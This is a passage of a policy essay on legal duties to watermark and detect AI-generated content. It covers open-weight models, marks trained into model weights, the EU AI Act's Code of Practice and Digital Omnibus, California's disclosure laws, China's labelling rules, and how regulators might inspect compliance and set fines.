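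The explanations overlap, because racing can affect testing by speeding up releases. Free Systems lists system cards for new OpenAI models in February, March and April 2026. At one release a month, a test of 20 business days would fill almost the whole gap between models. Each update may be small enough to need less testing, but a company that releases every month partly to keep up with rivals has let competition set the length of its tests, even if nobody ordered shorter ones.

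Better data could separate the effect of racing on testing times from the effect of better tools and experience. If racing matters, tests should be shorter when a rival has just launched a model or is about to, even for models of similar size and risk. If tools and experience explain the change, tests should get shorter at a steady rate for all developers and find as many problems as before. The dozen or so published testing times are too few to tell. A rule requiring developers to publish the start and end dates of each outside test, the version tested and the problems found would provide better evidence than more leaked accounts.

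A detector test is easier to protect from haste than a search for unknown dangers. The tester knows in advance what to measure, can reuse the same human-written texts for every model, and can automate nearly all of the work. At 5,000 tokens a second, a provider could generate 30,000 answers of 400 tokens in 40 minutes. Building a good detector may take months, but the company can do that while it trains the model. A provider that blamed a detector test for a long delay would therefore need to justify the claim, and a regulator could insist on the full test without doing much harm to the provider's competitive position.

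## Applying the duty to openly released models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Such models are the hardest case for a detection duty because separate software usually marks their output, and whoever runs the model can replace that software with a version that doesn't. The software that picks each token adds the usual text watermark, and the program that saves a picture attaches the signed metadata.

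Including the marking software in the download creates a second problem, because the secret key has to go with it and anyone could then read the key and forge marks. For signed metadata, Bontcheva and colleagues' Code requires signatories to keep signing keys confidential, except where the setting makes that impossible, such as when a model runs on the user's own machine. A signature proves little about a file's origin if thousands of people hold the key.

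### The answers proposed in 2023

Knott and colleagues relied mainly on the small number of core models and on licences that would bind later versions. They cited a 2023 study of 15,821 language models on Hugging Face as evidence that most open models descend from a few. They also suggested obfuscating the marking code, which means rewriting it so that it still works but is hard to understand or change.

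Relying on the core models means depending on the companies that make them. By December 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, and trailed the best closed models by some months. Even Meta's Sander and colleagues tested their TextSeal watermark on Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model. With few core developers, a regulator has fewer companies to deal with. But a developer who adapts a core model may take only its weights, so a mark in the original software would not pass to the new version.

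The licence idea has fared worse. Under the AI Act, an open-source licence lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the software, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on removing part of it. The Code therefore requires ordinary signatories to prohibit the removal of metadata marks, but lets open-source developers instead describe leaving the marks in place as good practice in their documentation. A stricter licence would still be hard to enforce, because the developer would have to show without the mark that a text came from its model.

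Stable Diffusion, an image generator released for download in 2022, was an early test of whether watermarking code would be hard to remove. Its standard software added an invisible watermark, which users could disable with a trivial edit. Obfuscating the code would make such edits harder, but people could still run the same weights with another program. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only its own program could read them, but the model would then no longer be open in the usual sense.

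In 2024 Knott and colleagues conceded that users of open-source generators can change or remove the detection code. They also noted that people can use these generators to practise evading other companies' detectors. They recommended that the law prevent developers from releasing new frontier models, the most capable ones, as open source.

Banning open release would work better than a licence clause, since nobody can recall weights once they are downloaded. But detection alone is a weak reason for a ban, because researchers use open models to measure how watermarks fail, and a ban in one country would not stop developers in another. A legislature might have stronger reasons, such as keeping models from helping with cyberattacks, and should argue for a ban on those grounds.

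### Marks trained into the weights

A mark built into a model's weights would appear in its output whichever program ran the model. Fernandez and colleagues showed how to do this for images in *The Stable Signature* (2023). The last part of their generator is a decoder, which turns the model's internal description of a picture into pixels. They retrained the decoder so that every picture it produced carried a hidden signature. A year later, in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu and colleagues removed the signature by training the decoder further, while keeping the pictures' quality.

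For text, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes training one model to imitate another that used an ordinary watermark. With green lists, for example, the student model itself learns to prefer green words, so the software running it needs no key. But the student has to learn which words are green in each context. If the list depends on one previous token and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, there are 50,000 lists to learn. If it depends on the previous four, there are about six billion billion, which is far too many. Learned watermarks therefore have to follow simple rules, which outsiders can probably work out more easily.

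Gu and colleagues trained student models to produce text with a readily detectable watermark, although the models needed many more examples to learn the schemes that distort text least. Further training on ordinary text then removed the watermark.

*GaussMark* (Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin, 2025) dispenses with imitation. The developer adds a small random number to each of a chosen set of weights and keeps those numbers secret. To check a text, the detector calculates how a slight increase in each of these weights would change the probability that the model assigns to the text. If the marked model wrote the text, these effects tend to line up with the secret numbers. With ξ for the list of secret numbers, σ for their standard deviation and g for the list of effects, the test score is

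ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖).

In text unrelated to the secret numbers, the detection score ψ follows a standard bell curve, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. The watermark doesn't slow the model's writing, and it survives some editing. Checking for the watermark takes more computation than checking for an ordinary one, because the detector has to run the model.

People who download a model also edit the model itself. They train it further for a particular job, merge it with another model, or store its weights with fewer digits so it fits on a smaller machine. Gloaguen and colleagues tested existing marks against such changes in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) and found that none was durable. This is more serious than a successful attack because a hospital that adapts a model to its own records could erase the mark without knowing it existed.

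A later paper, *MarkTune* (2025), is more hopeful. Zhao, Wu and Block trained a model to strengthen the GaussMark signal while preserving the quality of its text. They report that the mark was nearly as strong as ordinary watermarks and survived further training intended to remove it. But one of GaussMark's inventors helped run those tests, and other kinds of training may affect the mark differently. Before such marks become compulsory, an independent body should apply a standard set of common modifications to each marked model and measure the detection rate after each one.

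Marks can also reach an open model by accident. Sander and colleagues call TextSeal "radioactive" because a model trained on its marked output inherits a detectable trace. This could help a company show that a rival had copied its model, but it is much less useful to a teacher. If the trace raised the share of green words from 50% to 51%, the formula for green lists would give a 400-token essay a score of z = 0.4, which is no evidence. Reaching z = 4 would take 40,000 tokens.

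### What the EU requires

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) treat open-source weights like any other bare model, so a developer that publishes only weights has no duty under Article 50(2), but one that publishes them inside a chat program probably does.

The duty instead falls on whoever turns the weights into a system. A company that builds a chatbot on downloaded weights and sells it under its own name is a provider, as is a public authority that develops a chatbot for its own use. Systems built and used only for scientific research are exempt until people begin using them for anything else.

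It is harder to say how the duty applies to a person running a model at home. The Act exempts personal use from the duties it places on people who use AI systems, but the provider of the system must still mark its output. Someone who combines model weights with software they wrote themselves may have no outside provider, and an inspector is unlikely ever to find them.

The EU has one possible route to the developer, through the Act's rules on "systemic risk". Developers of general-purpose models that pose this risk must take steps to reduce it, and the European Commission says these steps may include marking at the level of the model "where appropriate". This could cover the most capable open-weight models, but it gives a regulator much less to rely on than an explicit duty.

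The first draft of the Code, by Bontcheva (2025) and the other chairs, would have required signatories that release open-weight models to build marks into the weights during training. The second draft, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, dropped this requirement.

| | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in open weights | Required | No specific rule | No specific rule |
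| Marking by companies that supply models | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Open-source developers' terms on removing marks | Must prohibit it | Enough to alert users to the prohibition | Enough to describe leaving metadata in place as good practice |

Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reported the March changes as a relaxation for companies that supply models. The chairs said they had made measures voluntary where the first draft went beyond the Act. They did not say that marks in weights had failed technically. If that is the reason, better research alone will not bring the requirement back, and legislators would have to extend the Act to models.

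Developers of open models can sign the Code even if Article 50 does not bind them, as Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*. They may have a commercial reason to sign, because a European company building a chatbot would save work by choosing a model that already marks its output.

### California's duty on hosting sites

Knott and colleagues left open whether their rule should apply to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. California will regulate these sites directly from 1 January 2027. A site that offers the code or weights of generative AI systems for download in the state must not knowingly offer a system whose output lacks the disclosures described in the California AI Transparency Act. Article 50 contains no similar duty.

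A few well-known sites distribute models from thousands of developers, many of them abroad. California can take action against an American site much more easily than against an anonymous developer or a company in Beijing. A site can also stop offering an unmarked model to new users, although it can't affect copies already downloaded.

The word "knowingly" weakens the duty because a site that never tests its models may not know that one fails to mark its output. It is also unclear what counts as a system that places disclosures. If a model comes with marking software that users can bypass, the site could argue that the system complies as supplied. California's rules on marks cover only images, video and audio, so they probably do little about models that write text.

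A workable version of the duty would require the uploader to declare whether the model marks its output, and the hosting site to test any model that passes a set number of downloads. Each test should run the model first with the supplied software and then with a common alternative. The results would show users and regulators whether the mark is in the weights or only in the program around them. People could still get unmarked models from foreign sites or from each other, but fewer would come across one without looking for it.

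### Does one unmarked model defeat the duty?

Openly released models arguably defeat the duty, because anyone who wants to avoid detection can download one that doesn't mark its output. The duty then catches only people who aren't trying to hide their use of AI. Open models trail closed ones by some months, but this gap offers little protection, because an unmarked model from last year can write a school essay or a fake product review well enough.

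Knott and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that a few popular generators would produce most content. They based this on research into how online markets reward a few winners, and gave no figures for the use of AI generators. The survey by MIDiA Research partly supports them, since ChatGPT and Gemini had by far the most users, but it did not measure how much each person produced. One spam business using a downloaded model might publish more than thousands of students using chatbots.

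The size of the loss depends on how many people switch. Suppose students hand in 1,000 AI-written essays, 900 of them from services that mark their text, and a detector catches 80% of the marked essays, or 720. If half of the 900 writers move to an unmarked model, the detector catches 360. The duty is then half as effective, but still useful. It fails completely only if everyone switches, and many people use AI without planning to deceive anybody or thinking about detection.

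Running the best open models is also harder than the argument implies. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 500 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Most people would therefore use a model of that size through a company's servers, and a company that offers such a service in the EU under its own name must mark the output. The regulator cannot in practice police smaller models that run on a laptop, but they generally write less well.

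OpenAI currently marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, so a student in Canada can get unmarked text from the most popular chatbot more easily than from an open model, without downloading anything. Extending default marking beyond the EU would probably affect far more people than any rule on open models.

The argument is right about organised deception. A state propaganda unit or a fraud gang has the skill and motive to run its own model, so a detection duty will rarely catch it. Content-only detectors are the better tool against such groups, and open release helps the people who build them. They can download a new model on the day it appears and generate as many training samples as they need, without asking the developer for access. They would still have to keep up with private modified versions, whose output they may see only after a campaign has begun.

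## Keeping the duty in force when states compete

Governments that regulate AI worry that their companies will fall behind foreign ones. In July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked the EU for a two-year pause on parts of the AI Act. They warned that unclear, overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness "in the global AI race", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) quotes the order's aim of "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

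### Does the argument apply to detection?

The argument is strongest against rules that limit what models can do. If one country banned very large training runs, its companies would build weaker models and foreign rivals could overtake them. A detection duty sets no such limit, and in tests so far text watermarks have had little effect on quality or speed.

The duty also depends on where the customer is, so a company can't escape it by having its headquarters elsewhere. Mistral, which is French, and OpenAI must both mark the text their systems generate for people in the EU, but neither has to for people in Chicago. Mistral would lose more if marks put Europeans off AI altogether, since a larger share of its customers is presumably European, but those customers can't avoid marks by switching to OpenAI.

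Compliance still costs money, which is hardest on small firms. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), four trade associations point out that a company building on someone else's model can't add a text watermark without access to the software that runs the model. Many European start-ups are in this position, and their best hope is that their suppliers will mark the text, as Anthropic now does by default.

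A strict release condition would strengthen the argument, because businesses in the country that imposed it could get each new model later than their foreign competitors.

Few people make the competitiveness argument about detection duties specifically. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that differing state rules "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), but he was talking about state AI laws in general. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, was also talking about these laws in general when its chief economist estimated that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The figure rests on CCIA's own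 assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Jacobs reports in *EU will require companies to label AI-generated content starting Sunday* that Google's Karen Massin objected to the EU's transparency rules themselves, saying the added complexity could confuse users. She did not say that Google would lose ground to a foreign rival.

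### Two short delays

California had planned to start on 1 January 2026, but the California Legislature's *AB 853* (2025) moved the date to August. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports that the state timed the start to match the EU's, and that Senator Josh Becker, the law's co-author, called the coordination unprecedented.

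A month after California passed that change, the EU proposed extra time for systems already on the market. In a race to deregulate, California would have followed, but it did not. California's duty therefore applied to large existing image, audio and video generators from August to December 2026, while the EU's did not yet.

The EU's extra time came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that became Regulation 2026/1744. The length of the extension changed several times.

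| Date | Proposal or decision | Extra time for marking | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | Leaked Commission draft | 12 months | Existing |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission's proposal | 6 months | Existing |
| January 2026 | CCIA Europe's request | 12 months, with text postponed further | New and existing |
| March 2026 | Parliament's position | 3 months | Existing |
| May 2026 | Final compromise | 4 months | Existing |

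The leaked draft appears in CMS's *LEAKED* (2025), and Parliament's shorter period appears in Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* describes the compromise. The new regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The AI Act was amended as part of a Commission plan to make the EU more competitive by cutting regulation, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. But the Commission gave a narrower reason for the extra time on marking. In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), it told member states that adding technical measures to an existing system is harder, and that providers would need time after the Code of Practice was finished. Recital 38 of the regulation, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on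 AI*, likewise refers to giving providers time to adapt "without disrupting the market".

The timetable supports the Commission's position. The final Code came out in June and the guidelines on 20 July, so a provider that waited for both had thirteen days to comply.

The Commission's estimates also suggest that the delay did little for competitiveness. It expected the whole package to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Niestadt lists the savings from changing the staff-training duty (€222.75 million), postponing the rules for high-risk systems (up to €204 million) and helping mid-sized companies (€2.5 million). These add up to €429.25 million, which leaves about €0.25 million for everything else, including the extra time for marking. The estimate does not count customers a company might keep by marking later.

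CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents its requests as a way to make Europe competitive, but justifies them mainly by the Code's lateness. It makes a fair point about new systems, whose providers had also been waiting for the Code. Its request to postpone text marking until "effective technical solutions exist" is harder to accept. Google had been marking Gemini's text since 2024, and because the request set no end date, companies that develop watermarks could have extended the delay by not finishing them.

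The associations tried again on 3 July, a month before the duty's start date, asking the Commission for flexibility until text watermarking matured and for translations and summaries not to trigger the duty automatically. The final guidelines exempted translations but not summaries. The associations also asked the Commission not to turn the voluntary Code into a standard for everyone, but under the guidelines, companies that don't sign it are still expected to compare their own measures with it.

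The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by sixteen months because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. But the marking duty kept its original date for new systems, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that the extra time for existing systems ended on 2 December.

A duty can also start late in practice without any change to the law. According to *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści*, Poland's regulator gained the power to inspect and fine companies only on 28 October, nearly three months after the duty began.

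### Washington against the states

The US federal government has never required AI companies to mark their output. In October 2023, President Biden ordered federal agencies to study ways of labelling and detecting synthetic content, and to prepare guidance on marking the government's own material. One result was a technical report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in November 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. This ended a federal programme that might have led to common standards, but removed no duty from companies.

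Trump's December 2025 order threatens state laws more directly. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and requires the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that the list must include laws requiring disclosures that could violate the constitutional right to free speech. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Federal Communications Commission must also consider a federal transparency standard that would override state standards.

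Either measure could affect California's detection duty. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* left open whether the list would include state laws on watermarks and provenance data. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that the list and the communications regulator's work were both stalled in May 2026.

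A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each step of the campaign (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The administration therefore needs a court ruling or a new statute to override state laws, and Congress has been reluctant to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

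In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while letting them enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. A detection duty could fall on either side of that line, because it protects consumers by telling companies how to build their generators. A House draft in June raised the same difficulty. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI systems, but not on laws about how people use them.

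The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Marks and detectors do not obviously belong to any of these areas, although a company might argue that "risk transparency" includes them. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published a revised outline that would let stronger state laws stand even in these areas. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

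The November elections make a federal override even less likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress. Industry still wants a national standard, and at a panel on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states should keep control of deepfakes and fraud. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in objecting to a three-year freeze, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

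The courts may be the greater danger to the duty. They have already blocked two California laws on election deepfakes, one that banned people from distributing some deceptive material and another that required platforms to remove or label it. The detection law should be easier for the state to defend because it bans no content and requires only the disclosure of facts about a file's origin.

### California's wider, lighter law

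While Washington argued about overriding state laws, California extended its own. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect the same day. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), it removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the duty now covers small public services, such as a voice-cloning tool with 20,000 customers.

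The new version is lighter in other ways. It replaces the "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool", which a provider may supply itself or through a qualifying third party. It requires hidden marks only as far as technically feasible and, until 2029, exempts systems designed mainly to assist people with disabilities. The June draft would also drop the duty to offer users a visible label, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1000* (2026).

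International competition hardly featured in the debate. Becker said that the old wording no longer described the leading technology, and that some marks might not work with the standards that platforms use to read them. TechNet, an industry group, offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it further, including by exempting services sold to businesses. No organisation registered opposition, and the Senate had passed the bill by 33 votes to 1.

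Some of the changes may weaken the duty. A tool that verifies disclosures is of little use once someone has removed the mark, and providers can dispute what is "technically feasible." But California included small firms, which would have been the easiest to exempt on grounds of competitiveness.

### China regulated first

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, eleven months before the EU's duty began, and Chinese companies must also comply with the EU rule when they sell in the EU. These requirements count against the competitiveness argument when it assumes, as it often does, that a rival state will leave its companies unregulated.

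China's reasons differ from those of the 2023 group. The stated aims of the Measures are the healthy development of AI and the protection of citizens' rights and the public interest. Labels help officials fight fraud and rumours, and they suit a government that already controls what people may publish. A user may ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

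Platforms, which already answer to the state for what their users post, do much of the work. They must check content for the hidden label. If it is missing, they label the content as possibly AI-generated when the user says that AI made it, and as suspected when the user says nothing but they find other signs of AI. Readers therefore get a warning without using a detector, though they must trust the platform's judgement.

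This disproves the claim that China won't regulate AI content, but only for services that companies offer to the public in China. The rules do not require Chinese companies to build marks into the weights of models they release for download. A government may be willing to regulate what its citizens read and still let unmarked models go abroad, and the strongest open-weight models available are Chinese.

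The Nation Thailand names South Korea and India among the other countries regulating AI content. Both have made their rules easier to meet without abandoning them. South Korea's AI Basic Act has required providers to label generated content since January 2026, but the government promised at least a year without fines to let companies adjust. India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require visible labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata, but dropped an earlier proposal that the label cover at least a tenth of each image.

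### How one market's rule spreads

A company that must mark its output in one large market can mark it everywhere or run two versions of its service. The choice depends on whether running two versions costs more than marking output in its other markets. If companies choose to mark everywhere, the result is the Brussels effect that Knott and colleagues predicted in 2024.

Anthropic's worldwide watermark is the best example. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* suggests that a single version was simpler and cheaper to build and test. This fits Anthropic's explanation that it could not durably limit the watermark by region.

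OpenAI's decision to mark text by default only in the EU shows that a company can separate its markets. In the earlier example of a company with 100 users, 20 of them in the EU, if 30% of users disliked marks enough to leave, the company could lose another 24 users by marking everywhere. If only 3% would leave, it could lose about two more, and running two versions would hardly be worth the trouble. OpenAI evidently thinks running two versions is worth the trouble, or wants to limit the harm while the technology is new.

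Marks that companies introduced voluntarily are not examples of the Brussels effect. Google was marking Gemini's text and OpenAI was marking its images before the EU duty began.

The EU could push OpenAI towards wider marking without passing a new law. Hamit (2026) notes that the rules apply to companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it. For example, a marketing agency in Toronto might use ChatGPT to write advertisements for German shops. Such use is foreseeable, so if the Commission enforced the rules strictly, OpenAI would find it hard to defend a marking default that depends on where the customer is.

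Rules also spread when legislatures copy each other. California matched the EU's starting date, and in Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group that wrote the Code's rules for providers called the two regimes aligned. They are roughly aligned on images, video and audio, but California still requires nothing for text. California's rules may also affect the rest of America because of the state's size. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* argues that companies often build their nationwide privacy and AI programmes around the state's rules.

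### What could hold states together

A state can best protect the duty from competition with other states by applying it to every company that sells in its market. This doesn't put its own companies at a disadvantage at home, and it doesn't require a treaty. Another state that repealed its duty would gain little, because its companies would still have to mark whatever they sold abroad, and its own readers would lose the most. One country can therefore maintain a detection duty alone more easily than a limit on training, which would hold back only its own developers. Enforcement is the weak point, since a government may hesitate to fine the companies of a powerful ally.

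Shared technical standards make it cheaper to comply in several places. The June version of California's bill required provenance data to work with widely adopted standards, which favours C2PA, and the EU's Code also requires signed metadata. A company can probably meet both requirements with one metadata record in each file. China has its own mandatory metadata standard, so a company selling there needs a second record. No such standard exists for text watermarks, but signatories to the Code must make their detectors work together by February 2027, and the method they choose could become the standard.

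Under mutual recognition, a detector that passed a test in one jurisdiction would count as tested in another. This would help small companies most, because they can least afford to repeat the tests. The EU and California could start with images, where their rules are closest, but they would first have to agree on error rates, which neither law sets. Without a common minimum standard, companies would take their detectors to the most lenient authority. Recognition between China and the others is unlikely, because each government would have to trust the other's officials.

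International declarations have done the least so far. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. Neither promise concerns marks or detectors. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

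The EU's Code has done more to bring companies from different countries under the same rules. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to Hamit, and they include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. American companies have thus accepted detailed detection commitments that their federal government has never asked of them. They had a practical reason, since signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with EU law. That reason would disappear if the EU repealed the duty or stopped enforcing it.

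## Checking compliance and penalising failure

An inspector can check much of a provider's compliance with a detection duty from an ordinary customer account, without the provider's help or, in the EU, its knowledge. SpringLex's *Article 74 Market surveillance and control of AI systems* reproduces a rule that lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product law, use certain inspection powers remotely, including the power to obtain product samples under a cover identity. Secrecy is useful because a provider that recognised an inspector's account could give it better-marked output, or a better detector, than the public gets.

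### How an inspection would work

The inspector starts on the provider's home page and looks for the detector as a first-time visitor would, recording how long it takes to find and whether it requires payment. In California, the inspector can also submit a marked file containing an invented person's details to check that the tool hides personal data, as the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.2* requires.

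Next the inspector generates samples, perhaps 300 images on varied subjects, through the app, the website and any route the provider sells to developers. The inspector runs each file through the detector exactly as downloaded, then again after ordinary handling, such as being screenshotted, cropped or sent through a messaging app. If the detector recognises 90% of 300 images, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Even if it recognises every image in a sample of 20, its true miss rate could be as high as about 14%.

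When the detector misses an untouched file, either the provider failed to mark it or the detector failed to read the mark. If the mark is signed metadata, an independent program can usually show which happened. If it is a secret watermark, the authority would have to demand the provider's documents or a test with the provider's key.

The inspector also needs controls, because a detector that labelled everything AI-generated would flag every sample. The controls should include photographs and recordings that people made, some edited with ordinary software, and AI content from other companies.

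For each file, the inspector records whether the tool was right, wrong or inconclusive, and how long it took. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, also wants detection tools to explain their results clearly. The inspector could check this by asking people outside the field to interpret a few results.

### Image generators before the duties applied

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 popular image generators more than a year before the EU duty began. They found most of the generators through Google Search, Apple's App Store and the download and trending lists on Hugging Face. They generated at least two images with each, usually one of "a PhD student" and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the companies' documentation and any available code, inspected the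 files' metadata, and ran the watermark detectors they could find.

| Type of system | Systems | Marked at least some images | Added a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App uses another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App doesn't say whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

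Five of the 19 marked only some of their images, and six relied on metadata alone, which a screenshot removes. Of the nine systems with visible labels, five let users remove them, sometimes for a fee. That left four systems, or 8%, with labels that users could not remove.

The main weakness was in apps built on other companies' models. Marks that a developer used in its own product often did not appear when someone else offered the same model. Six systems carried an invisible watermark that their providers had not disclosed, apparently added by a free software library used with popular open models. Some small companies may therefore have been marking images without knowing it.

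The 38% figure is probably a little low. Rijsbosch and colleagues may have missed undocumented watermarks, and they had to save some images by methods that may have stripped the metadata. But they also counted a system as marked if even one of its images carried a mark, which raises the figure. They published their inspection software, so a regulator could repeat the study cheaply and see what the law has changed.

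### The August census

In August 2026 the news site Indicator and WITNESS looked for the detectors. They chose thirteen providers that exceeded California's threshold of a million monthly users, according to traffic estimates from the analytics firms Semrush or Similarweb. The thirteen were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno, and TikTok. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

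A census of thirteen companies, involving 243 tests, found that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image made by the company's own tool.

Seven of these companies were also in the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, and all seven were already marking images then. Since only six companies in the census were new, at least one that marked its images in 2025 still had no dedicated detector in August 2026. Marking images evidently doesn't lead a company to build a public tool that reads the mark.

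The census is good evidence of missing detectors but weaker evidence of how well the existing ones work. If the tests were spread evenly over six detectors, each had about 40. A detector that recognises 95% of its company's images would recognise all 40 about one time in eight, so the perfect score may be partly luck. The sample also consists of large, well-known companies, several of which help to run the C2PA standard, and smaller providers may well do worse.

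Indicator describes the seven missing detectors as an apparent breach of current law. In August, that meant mainly California's law, because the EU had given existing systems until December to comply. SB 1000 has since let providers in California rely on a qualifying third party's tool, so some of the seven may now comply without having built a detector. Anyone repeating the census would have to check for third-party tools as well.

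The result still gives European regulators an argument for demanding better detectors. The AI Act requires detection to be reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and a detector that recognises all of one company's images suggests that the company's rivals could do much better. Regulators would need a larger test that includes altered images before relying on this argument.

### After the grace period

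When the EU's grace period ended on 2 December, the large providers had text watermarks, but Byrne reported that they were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Clubic reported that Anthropic was still preparing to mark the output of its older models, so an inspector should test each of those models separately.

Journalists can't repeat the August census for text while the public has no access to the large providers' text detectors. The Code permits restricted access for now, so limited access alone doesn't prove a breach. But it means only the authorities, or testers the companies approve, can find out whether the duty is working for text.

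### Who enforces the duty

National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into the very large platforms and search engines that the EU's Digital Services Act regulates. The Commission calls this role limited, but it probably covers ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Commission's *Article 75* gives the AI Office exclusive powers over such systems, with exceptions for some uses, such as by police and border authorities.

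The national authorities are responsible for the many small apps, where Rijsbosch and colleagues found the fewest marks. Only a handful of the 40 apps and websites they checked outside Hugging Face had a provider listed in an EU country, so many investigations would involve companies abroad. Some services may also not clearly belong to either level of enforcement. Mistral's Le Chat, for instance, made its images with another company's model when the researchers tested it.

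Staffing is another problem. Sweden's telecoms regulator, PTS, has a mandate to check marking that ends on 31 December 2026, when PTS merges into a new agency. According to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026), the new agency's instructions don't mention supervision under the AI Act. The AI Office is in a better position because it can recover the full cost of its enforcement from a company that broke the rules (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*).

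The public can help find breaches because, under the provisions in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to suspect one may complain to a market surveillance authority. For example, a photo editor whose detector repeatedly fails on known AI images could send in the files as evidence.

In California, the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* sets the penalty at $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A plaintiff who wins also recovers legal costs, which makes a case more affordable for a small city. Gonzalez reports in Compliance Week that Washington state plans similar requirements from January and that Oregon and New York are expected to follow.

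### What a breach would cost

The EU's maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to RGPD's *Article 99*. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with an annual turnover of €20 million risks a fine of up to €600,000.

Some press reports wrongly give 7% for this duty. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* confirms that the maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to practices that the Act prohibits. The confusion may have arisen because a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, which does carry the higher fine, also took effect on 2 December.

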